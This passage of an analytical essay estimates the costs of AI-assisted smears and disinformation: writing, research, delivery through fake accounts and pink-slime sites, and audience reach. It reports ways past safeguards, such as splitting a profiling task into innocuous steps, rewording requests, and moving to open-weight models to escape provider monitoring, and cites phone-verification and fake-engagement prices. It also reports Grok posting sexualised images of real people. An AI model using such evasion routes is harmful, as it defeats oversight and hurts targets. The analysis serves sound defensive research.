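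Without a reviewer, bad drafts go out along with good ones. Musser thought this tolerable mainly in campaigns meant only to distract people, but that view is now outdated. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) asked 2,340 people in Britain to tell model-written disinformation from text that people had written for the study. Two models, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, passed as human more often than the human writers did. Both date from 2024 or earlier, so a reviewer who only checks that text sounds human has had little to do for some time. Agents have also taken over much of the routine checking. Chen and colleagues' agent scored its own search results, threw out irrelevant pages and revised facts that later evidence contradicted.

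Longer texts are also cheap to generate. Williams and colleagues compared Gemini with a Chinese content service that charges about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words. Ten articles a day from the service would cost around $4,500 a month, while Gemini could produce the same volume for 30 cents. At $5 per million tokens, an article as long as the Matplotlib agent's, about 1,500 tokens, costs less than one cent.

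The often-cited cost of about one cent per message therefore covers only the writing. When an attack has to draw on facts about its target, research costs $1 to $4 per person and accounts for nearly all of the total. Cheaper writing can't reduce the total much further, so any large savings would have to come from cheaper research or from doing less of it.

### What one propaganda site did with AI

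Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a real operator's switch to AI. DCWeekly.org, which belonged to a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news site with invented journalists. Until September 2023 it copied articles almost word for word from a few partisan outlets. On September 20 it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could confirm the switch because the model's notes to its operator sometimes appeared in published articles. One article included a statement that GPT-3 had generated it.

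Wack and colleagues compared 22,889 articles from April to November of that year. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months before. They excluded the two months just before the switch, when the site had slowed down, to avoid exaggerating the increase. They measured topic diversity by entropy, which is zero when an article covers a single topic and rises as it covers more. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows only that the typical article mixed more topics, but the site was also drawing on a wider range of sources.

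Rewriting articles with AI hardly changed how persuasive they were. The researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten that the site had copied and ten that AI had rewritten. Both kinds made readers agree more with the article's main claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible either way.

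AI seems to have let the site's operators add the slant they wanted to mainstream articles that lacked it. Cheaper writing probably doesn't explain the 2.4 figure, since copying and pasting was already close to free. Wack and colleagues had no information about the site's costs and couldn't rule out that its operators changed something else at the same time.

The site's main job was to spread more than a dozen invented stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine. One accused President Zelenskyy of buying luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. The thousands of machine-rewritten news articles published alongside these dozen or so attacks were probably there to make the site look like a real newspaper. Cheap text made the attacks look more respectable rather than more numerous. The stray notes also suggest that nobody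 was reading every article before it went up. If so, the operators were already doing without a reviewer in 2023, and the occasional embarrassing mistakes that resulted helped researchers work out their methods.

### The cost of being right

Checking facts is still expensive. Chen and colleagues limited their main experiment to 30 people because the results had to be verified by hand, which meant checking around 8,000 facts for a single tool. Their human experts took about 70 seconds for each fact they found. At that pace and $25 an hour, confirming five facts would cost about $2.50, as much as the whole automated search. An accusation takes much longer to check than a job title. An honest reporter who heard that the accountant had stolen a client's refund would have to find the client, look at the records and ask the accountant for an explanation, which could take days.

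An attacker who doesn't care whether a story is true spends nothing on checking it. Carlini and colleagues point out that in hacking, if a model reports a nonexistent weakness in 10% of attempts, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. An attacker on someone's reputation may lose even less, because a false accusation can do as much damage as a true one. If seven of the 96 facts in the agent's file on the accountant are wrong, some of those errors may be more useful to the attacker than the correct facts. Someone willing to invent the accusation needs very little research, only enough correct detail to make it sound informed.

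Accuracy is still worth paying for in some attacks. A blackmailer has no leverage if the secret is false. An employer may check a claim about a fake degree, and an obvious mistake about where the target lives or works can discredit the rest of the attack. An attacker whom the victim can identify also risks a libel suit. Attackers therefore risk least by skipping fact-checking when they write anonymously about things that readers can't easily verify.

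### Refusals

Companies that host models can block requests for personalized attacks. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three ways to do this: filtering the request, having the model refuse, and filtering the finished text. Recent hosted models refused between 59.7% and 98.4% of prompts in standard collections of harmful requests.

Those rates probably don't carry over to smears. The standard tests mostly contain obviously harmful requests, but when a user asks for an angry review of an accountant who kept a client's refund, the model has no way to check whether the accountant kept it.

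Results from requests closer to defamation are mixed. Williams and colleagues asked 13 models, the newest from April 2024, to write news stories and social media posts about named members of the British parliament. Three of the four storylines were damaging: misusing campaign funds, colluding with China and being arrested for drug possession. The models refused 12.4% of the requests and avoided another 17.5% without openly refusing. Three older models accounted for most of the refusals, and they refused more often when the politician was a woman or belonged to the Labour Party.

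Newer models don't seem to be much stricter about falsehood in general. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused to write a fabricated post for 13 of 540 claims (2.4%) and Claude Opus 5 for 3 of 540 (0.6%). The other eight models never refused. But the experiment used a nonexistent entity, so there was no real victim to protect.

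Testing on real private individuals gave the most reassuring result. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how an open-weight model's developers tried to get it to produce false biographical details about private people and to go along with a lawsuit that had never happened. The model refused the vast majority of the requests for details and almost always rejected the lawsuit, except in a language with little training text. However, the scenario involved a user who looks someone up and accidentally gets a damaging falsehood, so it tested whether the model would make up a scandal, not whether it would write up one the user supplied.

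None of these is a refusal rate for the case that matters most here, a plain request to a current model to write a false accusation against a named private person. Even a high refusal rate might not cost an attacker much, because a failed attempt is nearly free. If a model refused 98.4% of the time and each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 63 attempts on average, which would cost less than 50 cents at three quarters of a cent each. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that has refused a request will usually refuse it again if the wording stays the same, but changing the wording can change the result. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four leading models for deliberately fallacious arguments and found that a single model's refusal rate for the same 80 claims could vary by nearly 100 percentage points, depending on how the request was framed and which fallacy it asked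 for. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) obtained harmful material in every category it tested, including harassment and defamation, from all 23 of its models.

Refusals do even less to stop research. When Chen and colleagues asked Google's own research agent for a profile of a person, it refused every time. The same underlying model refused only 3% of the time inside their agent, which splits the job into small steps that each look like ordinary searching and summarizing. Adding an instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks had almost no effect. Lermen and colleagues are also pessimistic about blocking such misuse, because the individual steps look ordinary.

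### Running a model at home

An attacker who keeps getting refusals, or worries about leaving records with a provider, can download an open-weight model instead. This costs more than using a hosted model, but not enough to matter. Williams and colleagues estimated that a month's worth of articles would cost $9 on a rented machine running Llama 3, compared with 30 cents for Gemini. That is still only 3 cents an article. Smaller models produced text of comparable quality on an ordinary personal computer, where the extra cost can be zero. Setting up the model also takes time and skill, but an attacker only has to do it once.

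Musser's model also shows how much monitoring it takes to push an operator off a hosted model. Let λ be the chance that the provider catches any one output, P the cost of getting access again after a ban, and p₁ and p₂ the usable shares of the hosted and the open model's drafts. The hosted model is worth using as long as

P·λ < (w/αL + IC) · (p₁ − p₂)/p₂

Musser put P at $6.84 on average, the cost of a little over an hour of a worker's time. If the open model is 90% as good as the hosted one, the last fraction is 1/9, and at 9.8 cents a draft the right-hand side is 1.1 cents. The operator will therefore switch to the open model if the provider catches more than about one output in 600, and better monitoring beyond that point makes no difference. Musser estimated that even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts, or 2.5 cents a post.

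That calculation is about propagandists who produce text in bulk. Someone with one target is harder to notice because they produce far less. If a provider catches one output in 500, a person who needs 20 drafts to write a satisfactory smear has about a 4% chance of being detected, and if detected can finish it with a model that runs on a laptop.

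## Estimating the cost of delivery and the effect of platform friction

A $3 file of facts and a one-cent article do no harm until someone puts the attack where other people, or the search engines and AI systems they rely on, can find it. The cheapest way is to post it from an ordinary account or a free blog, as the Matplotlib agent did, but a new account or blog usually has no readers. To look like a crowd, an attacker needs many accounts that last. To look like a newspaper, an attacker needs a website that search engines index and that readers mistake for a real publication. The attacker can build or buy such a site, or pay the owner of one to run the story. A private email to the target's employer avoids these requirements and has to get past little more than a spam filter.

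### What platforms make an attacker pay for

Suppose an attacker buys phone verifications at a price v, and a share s of them work. Making each new account look as if a real person uses it costs a, and the account publishes m posts before the platform closes it. Each post then costs

(v/s + a) / m

Phone checks and identity rules raise v. Platforms lower s when they block phone numbers that come from internet services instead of mobile carriers. Suspicion of new accounts raises a. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024), a study for a NATO-affiliated research center in Riga, describes how operators have fake accounts like posts, add friends and join discussions for a while before using them, because platforms often flag new accounts that behave oddly. Closing accounts lowers m.

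Rate limits cap how much one account can do in a given time. They don't change the price of an account, but an attacker in a hurry needs more accounts. Researchers face the same problem. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected public posts from X through ten accounts because X would have been more likely to limit or block a single account.

Two other kinds of friction don't appear in this formula. Taking down a post or ranking it low doesn't change what the attacker pays, but it reduces the share delivered or the number of readers in the formula for harm. A subscription requirement adds a monthly fee and creates a payment record. Someone who fears a libel suit may worry more about the record than the fee.

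### The price of a phone number

Most platforms require a new user to enter a code texted to a phone number. Businesses with thousands of SIM cards charge to receive these codes for other people, and the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (December 2025), the researchers found 17 sellers, narrowed them to the ten with the most web traffic, and use four at a time to calculate prices for more than 500 platforms in every country. They also record how many verifications each seller has in stock. Their analysis in the journal *Science* covers the year to July 2025.

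| Country of the phone number | Average price of a verification | Price of 100 | People an attacker could research for the same money, at $3 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $8 | 2 |
| UK | $0.10 | $10 | 3 |
| US | $0.26 | $26 | 8 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $324 | 108 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $493 | 164 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. They think such prices probably reduce malicious activity, but their data cover only the price of verifications, not how many people decided against buying them.

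A listed price can also understate the actual cost. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another, mostly because of the difference between virtual numbers and physical SIM cards. If a buyer also had to pay for failed attempts, 100 working accounts at the average American price would cost about $124 from the worse seller and $29 from the better one.

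Even $493 is a small sum for a business or a government, and most attackers can avoid paying it. Facebook users can't easily tell where someone registered an account, so an attacker can use a British number to write about a person in Osaka. WhatsApp and Telegram show an account's phone number, which makes a foreign one conspicuous. Verifications also cost much more for these apps, with a worldwide average of $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, compared with $0.10 for X and Instagram. The Cambridge team found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. Prices for Facebook and Instagram showed no link to elections. The most likely explanation is that political operators need local numbers on the two messaging apps and can use any number elsewhere. Making a country's SIM cards expensive therefore protects its people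 mainly on apps that reveal the number.

Sellers also adapt to national laws. They stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025, after Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of others, so the eight-cent price is out of date. Sellers based in Russia still offer numbers from other countries.

Verification lets a new account post, but the account has no followers or history, and nobody has a reason to look at it. Its owner can pay to make it look popular. Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk paid €58 for about 24,000 fake comments, likes, shares and views across six platforms, about a third of what a similar number had cost in their previous test. But fake likes come from other fake accounts, so they help only if they cause the platform's ranking system to rank the post higher or a passing reader to take it more seriously.

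### How long fake accounts last

Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk bought this engagement in August and September 2024 for 44 posts they had made themselves, then tracked how the platforms responded. After four weeks, the platforms had removed an average of 15% of the fake accounts the researchers had identified, and 86% of the fake activity remained. X removed 50% of the accounts, Facebook 25%, TikTok 3% and YouTube 2%. When accounts were reported, no platform removed more than 6% of them within five days. X did better over a longer period, as only 11% of the accounts that the center had reported to it in its 2022 study were still active when the researchers checked again.

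Sellers delivered 93% of the fake engagement within a day, so a campaign to make a rumor briefly popular would be over before most of the removals. Slow removal helps the victim more when an attack is meant to stay up under their name for years, because removing the account behind it can still cut the attack short.

X's record on accounts also doesn't mean that it acts quickly on what they post. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit by Qiwei and others in which, over three weeks, X removed none of the nonconsensual sexual images that the auditors reported as nonconsensual, but quickly removed images reported for copyright infringement.

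Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI will make fake accounts even harder to remove. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled personas that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal across several platforms, adjust to the reactions they get and need little human supervision. Detectors of coordinated campaigns generally look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. They could spot older botnets, or networks of automated accounts, because the accounts posted the same text at the same times. A language model can give each persona its own slang, schedule and opinions while all of them push the same story, which leaves much less similarity to detect.

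The article is about threats to democracy, such as faked public consensus and lost trust in institutions, but it includes a scenario close to a reputational attack. Thousands of personas could harass a journalist or an academic, adapting to each reply and looking like a spontaneous public reaction. The target might withdraw from public life before anyone worked out that the crowd was fake. Schroeder and colleagues say this scenario, like their others, depends on how platforms and governments respond.

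The removal rates suggest that most platforms caught too few crude fakes for a better disguise to matter much. An attacker who wanted 100 accounts to survive for four weeks would have had to open about 200 on X and 103 on TikTok. A perfect disguise would have reduced that to 100 on either platform, saving $10 on X and less than 50 cents on TikTok at ten cents per verification.

This calculation may not hold for large campaigns. Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk think their purchases probably escaped notice because they were so small, and a platform that misses a few thousand fake likes may still catch an operation with a million accounts. Swarms could help most with operations that large, by making one campaign look like many small, unrelated ones. An attack on the accountant wouldn't need that help, because a few dozen accounts would be enough and platforms already miss operations of that size.

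The test also used ordinary commercial bots, and no comparable experiment has measured how long AI personas last. The University of Cambridge mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. Researchers uncovered that network, so such networks can be caught, but the discovery doesn't show how many others remain undetected.

Making an account's posts sound human also doesn't help it get past friction that doesn't depend on behavior, such as a phone check. Schroeder and colleagues accept that detection will remain an arms race. They consider stronger proof of who or what is behind an account one of the most promising ways to raise the cost of mass manipulation. They suggest symbolic subscription fees and systems that verify a person without revealing their name. They also warn that millions of internet users have no identity documents, and that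 real-name rules would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers.

AI personas could save an attacker significant money by doing the work of making accounts look like real people's. Suppose that work takes an hour per account at $5.50, the middle of the range of troll-farm wages that Musser collected, and that each account publishes 20 posts. With a British number and a 90% success rate, verification costs 11 cents per account, and each post costs (0.11 + 5.50)/20, or 28 cents. Now suppose an agent does the same work for 35 cents, roughly what Chen and colleagues' agent probably spent on model time to research one person. The cost falls to 2.3 cents a post. If the platform then accepted only Japanese numbers, the cost would rise to 29 cents a post, about the same as with human labor and a British number. Expensive phone numbers could therefore cancel the saving from automation, but only on a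 platform that rejected cheap foreign ones.

### What happened when Grok removed the friction

In December 2025, X removed nearly all the friction from making and publishing fake sexual images of people. According to Fontana and colleagues, this used to take four steps: finding a suitable tool, getting a picture of the person, generating the image in private, and publishing it. Grok, the chatbot built into X, reduced these to one. A user could reply to a photograph with a request, and Grok would post the altered version in the same public thread.

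*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) uses counts from an analytics company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31 and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times as many.

The number of these images that were sexual is less certain. Conger and colleagues analyzed 525,000 images from the first week of January, using one AI model to find pictures of women and another to identify sexual pictures. They checked a selection by hand and concluded that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualized pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok had made since December 29. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI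 chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000, or 65%, were sexualized, which implies about 3 million in total.

With a sample that large, chance would shift the total by only about 30,000 either way, so it can't explain the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions, since the center also counted men and children and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children is less certain because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Both groups judged images by what they showed, so neither total is a count of real people who had not consented.

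Production became cheap and easy, but the idea also got publicity. X introduced the editing feature on December 29, according to The Independent, but interest surged on December 31, when X's owner, Elon Musk, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. If the two totals are comparable, Grok made about 100,000 images a day in the first two days and almost 500,000 a day after Musk's post. The one-step feature apparently raised the volume several times over even before his post, but most of the images came after it.

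On January 8, X limited image creation through Grok's X account to paying users. Conger and colleagues say this significantly reduced the number of images, but they don't give a figure. On January 14, X added technical limits on showing real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits covered only X, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* mentions reports that the separate Grok app was still undressing people.

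The best evidence on what happened afterwards comes from Fontana and colleagues, who sampled public conversations with Grok from February 19 to March 27. They could analyze 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041, a user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and received one. Excluding the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94%.

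These figures aren't directly comparable with January's 41% and 65%. Fontana and colleagues used a stricter definition, counted conversations instead of images, and couldn't see pictures that X or its users had already deleted. Even so, differences in method probably can't explain a fall from around half to 3%. Their sample can't show how much the total number of images fell.

The images that remained came from few people. The 1,526 cases involved 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases. The restrictions may have put off people acting on a whim and left a small group willing to pay and keep rewording their requests, but confirming this would take a breakdown of January's images by user. Nobody can say how much of the fall each restriction caused, because they came only six days apart, or how much was due to the public outcry and several government investigations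 at the time, or to the novelty possibly wearing off.

The episode is still better evidence for the behavior premise than any price list. A 14-fold rise in nine days shows that large numbers of people will make degrading pictures of others when it takes one sentence and someone has just given them the idea. Removing steps probably mattered much more than saving money. Saving a few steps matters less to the accountant's former partner, who is prepared to spend an evening on revenge, than to someone scrolling through X out of boredom. Sexualized images also degrade people even if nobody thinks they are real, while an accusation of theft does harm only if readers believe it.

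### Paying a fake newspaper

An attacker with money can avoid social media platforms by paying for an article on a website that poses as a local newspaper. Journalists call such sites "pink slime," after a processed meat product. *The mysterious media moguls behind London's pink slime propaganda machine*, an article by Dinneen in the newspaper City AM, describes the London Post, which had published around 23,000 articles under the byline "Ldn-Post." Most looked like copied press releases on subjects such as a new supermarket in Hounslow, but others advertised unregulated gambling sites or attacked wealthy people from the former Soviet Union.

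The site's owner decides what stays up, so the attacker needs no verified accounts and doesn't have to worry about removal. The main remaining friction is that search engines may not list the site or may rank it low. According to evidence in a later court case, Google News carried the London Post's articles. Dinneen argues that sites like this don't need many human readers, because repeated negative stories can influence the AI summaries in search results and the automated checks that banks run on customers.

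Promotional articles on such sites can be very cheap. Kennedy (2025), in *Dubious UK local news websites, Russian links and cash for coverage*, found another London news site that openly charged £25 to publish a press release, or £95 a month for up to seven articles a week, which is about £3 each at the full allowance. Kennedy's article doesn't indicate that this site sells attacks, which cost far more. Aris (2023), in *The fake media shakedown*, reports that a Ukrainian news outlet posing as a customer was quoted about $1,700 for one damaging article. PR companies told Aris that victims often had to pay up to $20,000 to have such an article taken down.

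AI can do little to lower a price of $1,700. The Chinese writing service in Williams and colleagues' comparison charged $15 for an article, so replacing a human writer with a free model would save the seller less than 1%. The customer is mostly paying for a site that search engines already list and an owner willing to publish the accusation. AI can fill a new site with ordinary-looking news, as it did for DCWeekly, but an established name is harder to produce. A trade publication claimed in 2018 that the group behind the London Post had bought Manchester TV, another of its titles, for $150,000.

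The financier Ovik Mkrtchyan sued the London Post over an October 19, 2024 article accusing him of leading a corruption network that embezzled public money in Uzbekistan. In *Mkrtchyan v 2Trom Media Group* (Fordham, 2026), the High Court awarded him £105,000 in damages, and the publisher must also pay £117,663 of his legal costs. *Russian propaganda website hit with record 'pink slime' payout* (Dinneen, 2026) calls it the largest publicly reported award against a site of this kind.

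Fordham estimated that people in the UK had read the article only thousands of times. The site gets about 50,000 visits a month, including foreign and repeat visitors. The damage came largely from financial firms that read the article. Less than six weeks after publication, the online bank Revolut began a compliance check on one of Mkrtchyan's companies. It suspended the company's account in January 2025 and announced in March that it would close both that account and a relative's personal account. Another financial firm refused to open an account for a second company. Fordham accepted that the article was an effective cause of these decisions.

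The publisher and its director never responded to the claim, however, so Mkrtchyan won by default and the judge worked from uncontested evidence. The link to the banks is an inference from the timing and from how little English-language coverage Mkrtchyan had before. His own evidence included other possible causes that a bank's compliance staff could have found. Anonymous Russian-language websites had been attacking him since August 2024, and Uzbekistan had detained him for three months earlier that year before clearing him of all charges. The judgment also cites press reports that the London Post's activities looked more like paid disinformation than journalism, but it doesn't establish who paid for this article or how much.

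A penalty of more than £220,000 would wipe out the income from well over a hundred articles at $1,700 each, but it makes publishing attacks much more expensive only if the publisher pays it. Dinneen visited the company's registered address, its supposed main office and other addresses linked to it, and found no one who had heard of its owners. In December 2025 the photographer Richard Southall won a £335 default judgment against the same publisher for using a picture without permission. Press Gazette reported that he had trouble collecting the money, and he told Dinneen that there was nowhere to send the bailiffs.

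The judge ordered the publisher to take down the article and put a summary of the judgment on its homepage. The article was still online when Dinneen reported the award on August 6, 2026, more than 21 months after its publication.

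## Estimating how many people see an attack

The most serious objection to the scaling argument is that cheap production only adds to material that hardly anyone reads. A page can stay online for years without being read. In the formula for harm, this objection concerns R, the number of readers per delivered attack.

### The case that supply was never the limit

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded* that more misinformation leads people to consume more of it only if it was scarce before, or if people wanted some that they couldn't find. They found no evidence of either. They were responding to many commentators' predictions that generative AI would flood the internet with falsehoods. False stories were already free, plentiful and cheap to make, yet the average internet user consumed very little of them. A small group of very active users consumed most of them,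 and these users seek such stories out because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan. Because attention is finite, only so many things can go viral, no matter how much people post.

They made a similar argument about personalization. A personalized message has no effect until it reaches its target, and generative AI doesn't improve the advertising and ranking systems that deliver it. So the bottleneck is the cost of reaching people. They credited this point partly to the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who also pointed out in 2023 that Photoshop had long let anyone make a convincing fake image.

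After the elections of 2023 and 2024, Simon and Altay (2025) argued in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that events had borne this out. They again called getting messages seen the "main bottleneck". They also cited an experiment in which AI could match human persuaders one to one, but only when people had to read the messages. Outside the laboratory, "exposure costs and audience sizes" limited AI's influence.

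The evidence in both papers is mostly about politics in rich democracies, and some of it doesn't carry over to attacks on a private person. For example, *Misinformation reloaded* estimates that the appeal of misleading content would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance between them. That estimate matters for the news a society consumes, but an accountant can lose a client to an attack even if the overall balance doesn't change.

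Simon and Altay allow that AI-generated content could have more impact in a "data void", a subject on which little has been published. They doubt that it would outperform authentic content even there, but a search for the accountant's name may turn up only a staff page and an old phone listing. However, data voids usually exist because few people are interested in the subject, so an attack can rank first in search results and still have very few readers.

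Finite attention also does less work in the objection than it seems to. Suppose people view V posts a day, chosen from M ordinary posts and N attacks, and that an attack is w times as likely to get a view as an ordinary post. Then

views of attacks = V · wN / (M + wN)

With 10 million views, a million ordinary posts and w = 1, a thousand attacks get 9,990 views and ten thousand get 99,010, nearly ten times as many. The total number of views is fixed, but the attacks take almost all of theirs from ordinary posts rather than from each other. They would start to crowd each other out only if they made up a large share of everything posted.

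A low w could also keep views down, since few people care what a stranger did with a client's refund. So could growth in M. If AI also multiplies ordinary posts by ten, the ten thousand attacks get 9,990 views in total, the same as the original thousand. The objection is therefore mainly about demand, which Simon and Altay also emphasize. It should hold well for unknown people but poorly for celebrities, whom strangers already enjoy reading about.

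### Operations that multiplied their output

State propaganda is the best test, because its operators have used AI to post in bulk and several research teams track the results. Much of the material is about wars and elections, but some consists of accusations against named politicians.

Early influence operations gained little audience from using AI. CyberScoop's *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience* describes Election Watch, a fake American news site that appeared in 2023. The site belonged to Doppelgänger, which Meta called the largest and most persistent Russian operation it had seen since 2017. An analyst at the security company Recorded Future found that posts promoting the site's articles got "a handful or so of views" at most. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* reported on five operations that had used its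 models and found no significant increase in their audiences as a result. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), OpenAI rated none of the five above 2 on the Breakout Scale, where 1 means that a campaign stayed within one community or platform and 6 means that it triggered a policy response or violence.

*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for Graphika, which analyzes online networks, compares a larger set of nine campaigns. It concludes that AI helped them produce more content faster, but the quality stayed low and few real users engaged. The table includes three of these cases, plus Election Watch.

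| Operation | Output | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Election Watch (Russian, 2023) | One fake news site, promoted by many social media accounts | A handful of views per post at most |
| Shadow Play (pro-China, 2023) | More than 4,500 videos on at least 30 YouTube channels | 120 million views, or about 27,000 per video, but few genuine comments |
| Operation Overload (pro-Russian, 2024 onwards) | Fake videos and AI voiceovers on X, TikTok, Telegram and Bluesky | Little beyond its own network; no view count |
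| CopyCop (Russian, 2025) | More than 200 new websites in a year | Minimal engagement with its posts; no view count |

Operation Overload is the closest to a smear campaign. One of its posts claimed that a medical condition made Maia Sandu, the president of Moldova, unfit for office. A related campaign, Operation Undercut, used AI-made cartoons and videos to accuse Sandu of corruption before the country's election in September 2025. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that engagement with Undercut came only from its own accounts and others that regularly amplify it. If a cheap attack on a head of state can't attract readers during an election, a similar attack on an accountant is unlikely to attract them either.

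Shadow Play fits the pattern less well. An attack seen by 27,000 people would be a disaster for most people. The views may be fake. At the price Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk paid for mixed fake engagement, 120 million views would cost about €290,000, which a government could afford. But people can also watch a video and believe it without commenting. Most of Graphika's evidence is about engagement, so it is stronger evidence that few people responded than that few people saw the content.

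CopyCop's posts got little engagement, yet Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report that VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, said the operation, which it calls Storm-1516, had very high visibility. Both can be true if a few stories got nearly all the attention, as happened at DCWeekly with the story about Zelenskyy's yachts. That story gave opponents of aid to Ukraine something they could use, and people with large followings repeated it.

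As of mid-2026, better models don't seem to have solved the problem of drawing an audience. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of accounts, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write posts against American data centers. The headline of PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* (2026) sums up the result as "basically nothing". But in 2023, Microsoft found that AI-generated images in Chinese propaganda drew more engagement from real users than earlier material had.

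These are all operations that somebody caught. CopyCop left AI prompts in its articles by mistake, and a more careful operation might be missing from the record. I expect moderate successes to go undetected more often than huge ones, since a story that reaches millions tends to attract investigators.

### A comparison with music streaming

Exposure is easier to measure in music, because a streaming service can count both uploads and plays. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) reports that the service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, mostly to collect royalties without real listeners. If that share still applies, real listening to AI tracks could be as low as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

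This gap supports the attention objection less strongly than it appears to, because part of it comes from Deezer's policies. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so the low share reflects those restrictions as well as listeners' taste. The result may differ on a platform that doesn't hold AI material back. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy cite a warning from the nonprofit AI Forensics that 25% of TikTok's top search results contained AI-generated imagery, most of it from automated accounts. Presumably few of those images were attacks on anyone, but they show that AI material can reach the top of search results.

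The comparison also sets a day's uploads against listening to the whole catalog. New human songs compete with decades of favorites too, and most probably get few streams. Songs also need repeat listeners, whereas an accusation can do harm after one reading. And a listener who wants jazz has millions of alternatives to an AI track, while someone who searches for the accountant may find almost nothing else to read about them.

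The comparison works better for the fraud. Uploaders who earn money from fake streams have a reason to keep uploading even if nobody listens, and propagandists can have a similar reason to keep posting. The Russian operatives in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused. People who are rewarded for activity won't necessarily stop when nobody reads their work, so N can keep growing even while R is close to zero.

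### Buying attention

An attacker who can't attract readers can pay to reach them. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026) covers the US midterm elections and cites the journalism institute Poynter for the figure. That is more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, which was therefore about $62,000 at most. Some of the ads were attacks in the sense used here, such as a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate, mentioned in Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026). Other ads used AI only in place of stock footage.

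The 3,000-fold rise in the use of AI doesn't mean that voters saw 3,000 times as many attacks, because many of the AI-made ads probably filled slots that campaigns would have bought anyway. American campaigns were already buying a lot of advertising. Simon and Altay put spending in the 2024 election cycle at more than $15 billion, including $1.35 billion on Google and Meta ads.

AI does little to make bought attention cheaper. If an attacker has a budget B, spends F on making the attack and pays a for each view, the number of views is

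R = (B − F) / a

Suppose a view costs one cent and the attacker has $100. If the attacker buys an article from the $15 writing service that Williams and colleagues priced, the remaining $85 buys 8,500 views. If a model writes the article for almost nothing, the attacker can buy about 10,000 views, or 18% more. With a budget of $10,000, the gain is only 0.15%. Spending $3 on a file of research about the accountant would mean buying just 300 fewer views.

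A former business partner with a grudge could still afford that, and could aim the ads at the accountant's town. But the partner could have done the same before language models existed, for nearly the same price. Advertising also leaves a payment record, and the platform can reject the ad.

### Borrowing readers from real outlets

Getting an established publication to run the story costs less than advertising, and AI seems to have helped most with this. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, covers two operations, which OpenAI calls "Bogus Bylines" (Iranian) and "Dark Clark" (Russian). The Iranian operators invented seven authors, used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to small outlets around the world, and got almost 100 published. The London-based Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 of them under four of the false names, according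 to an NBC News count that NPR cites.

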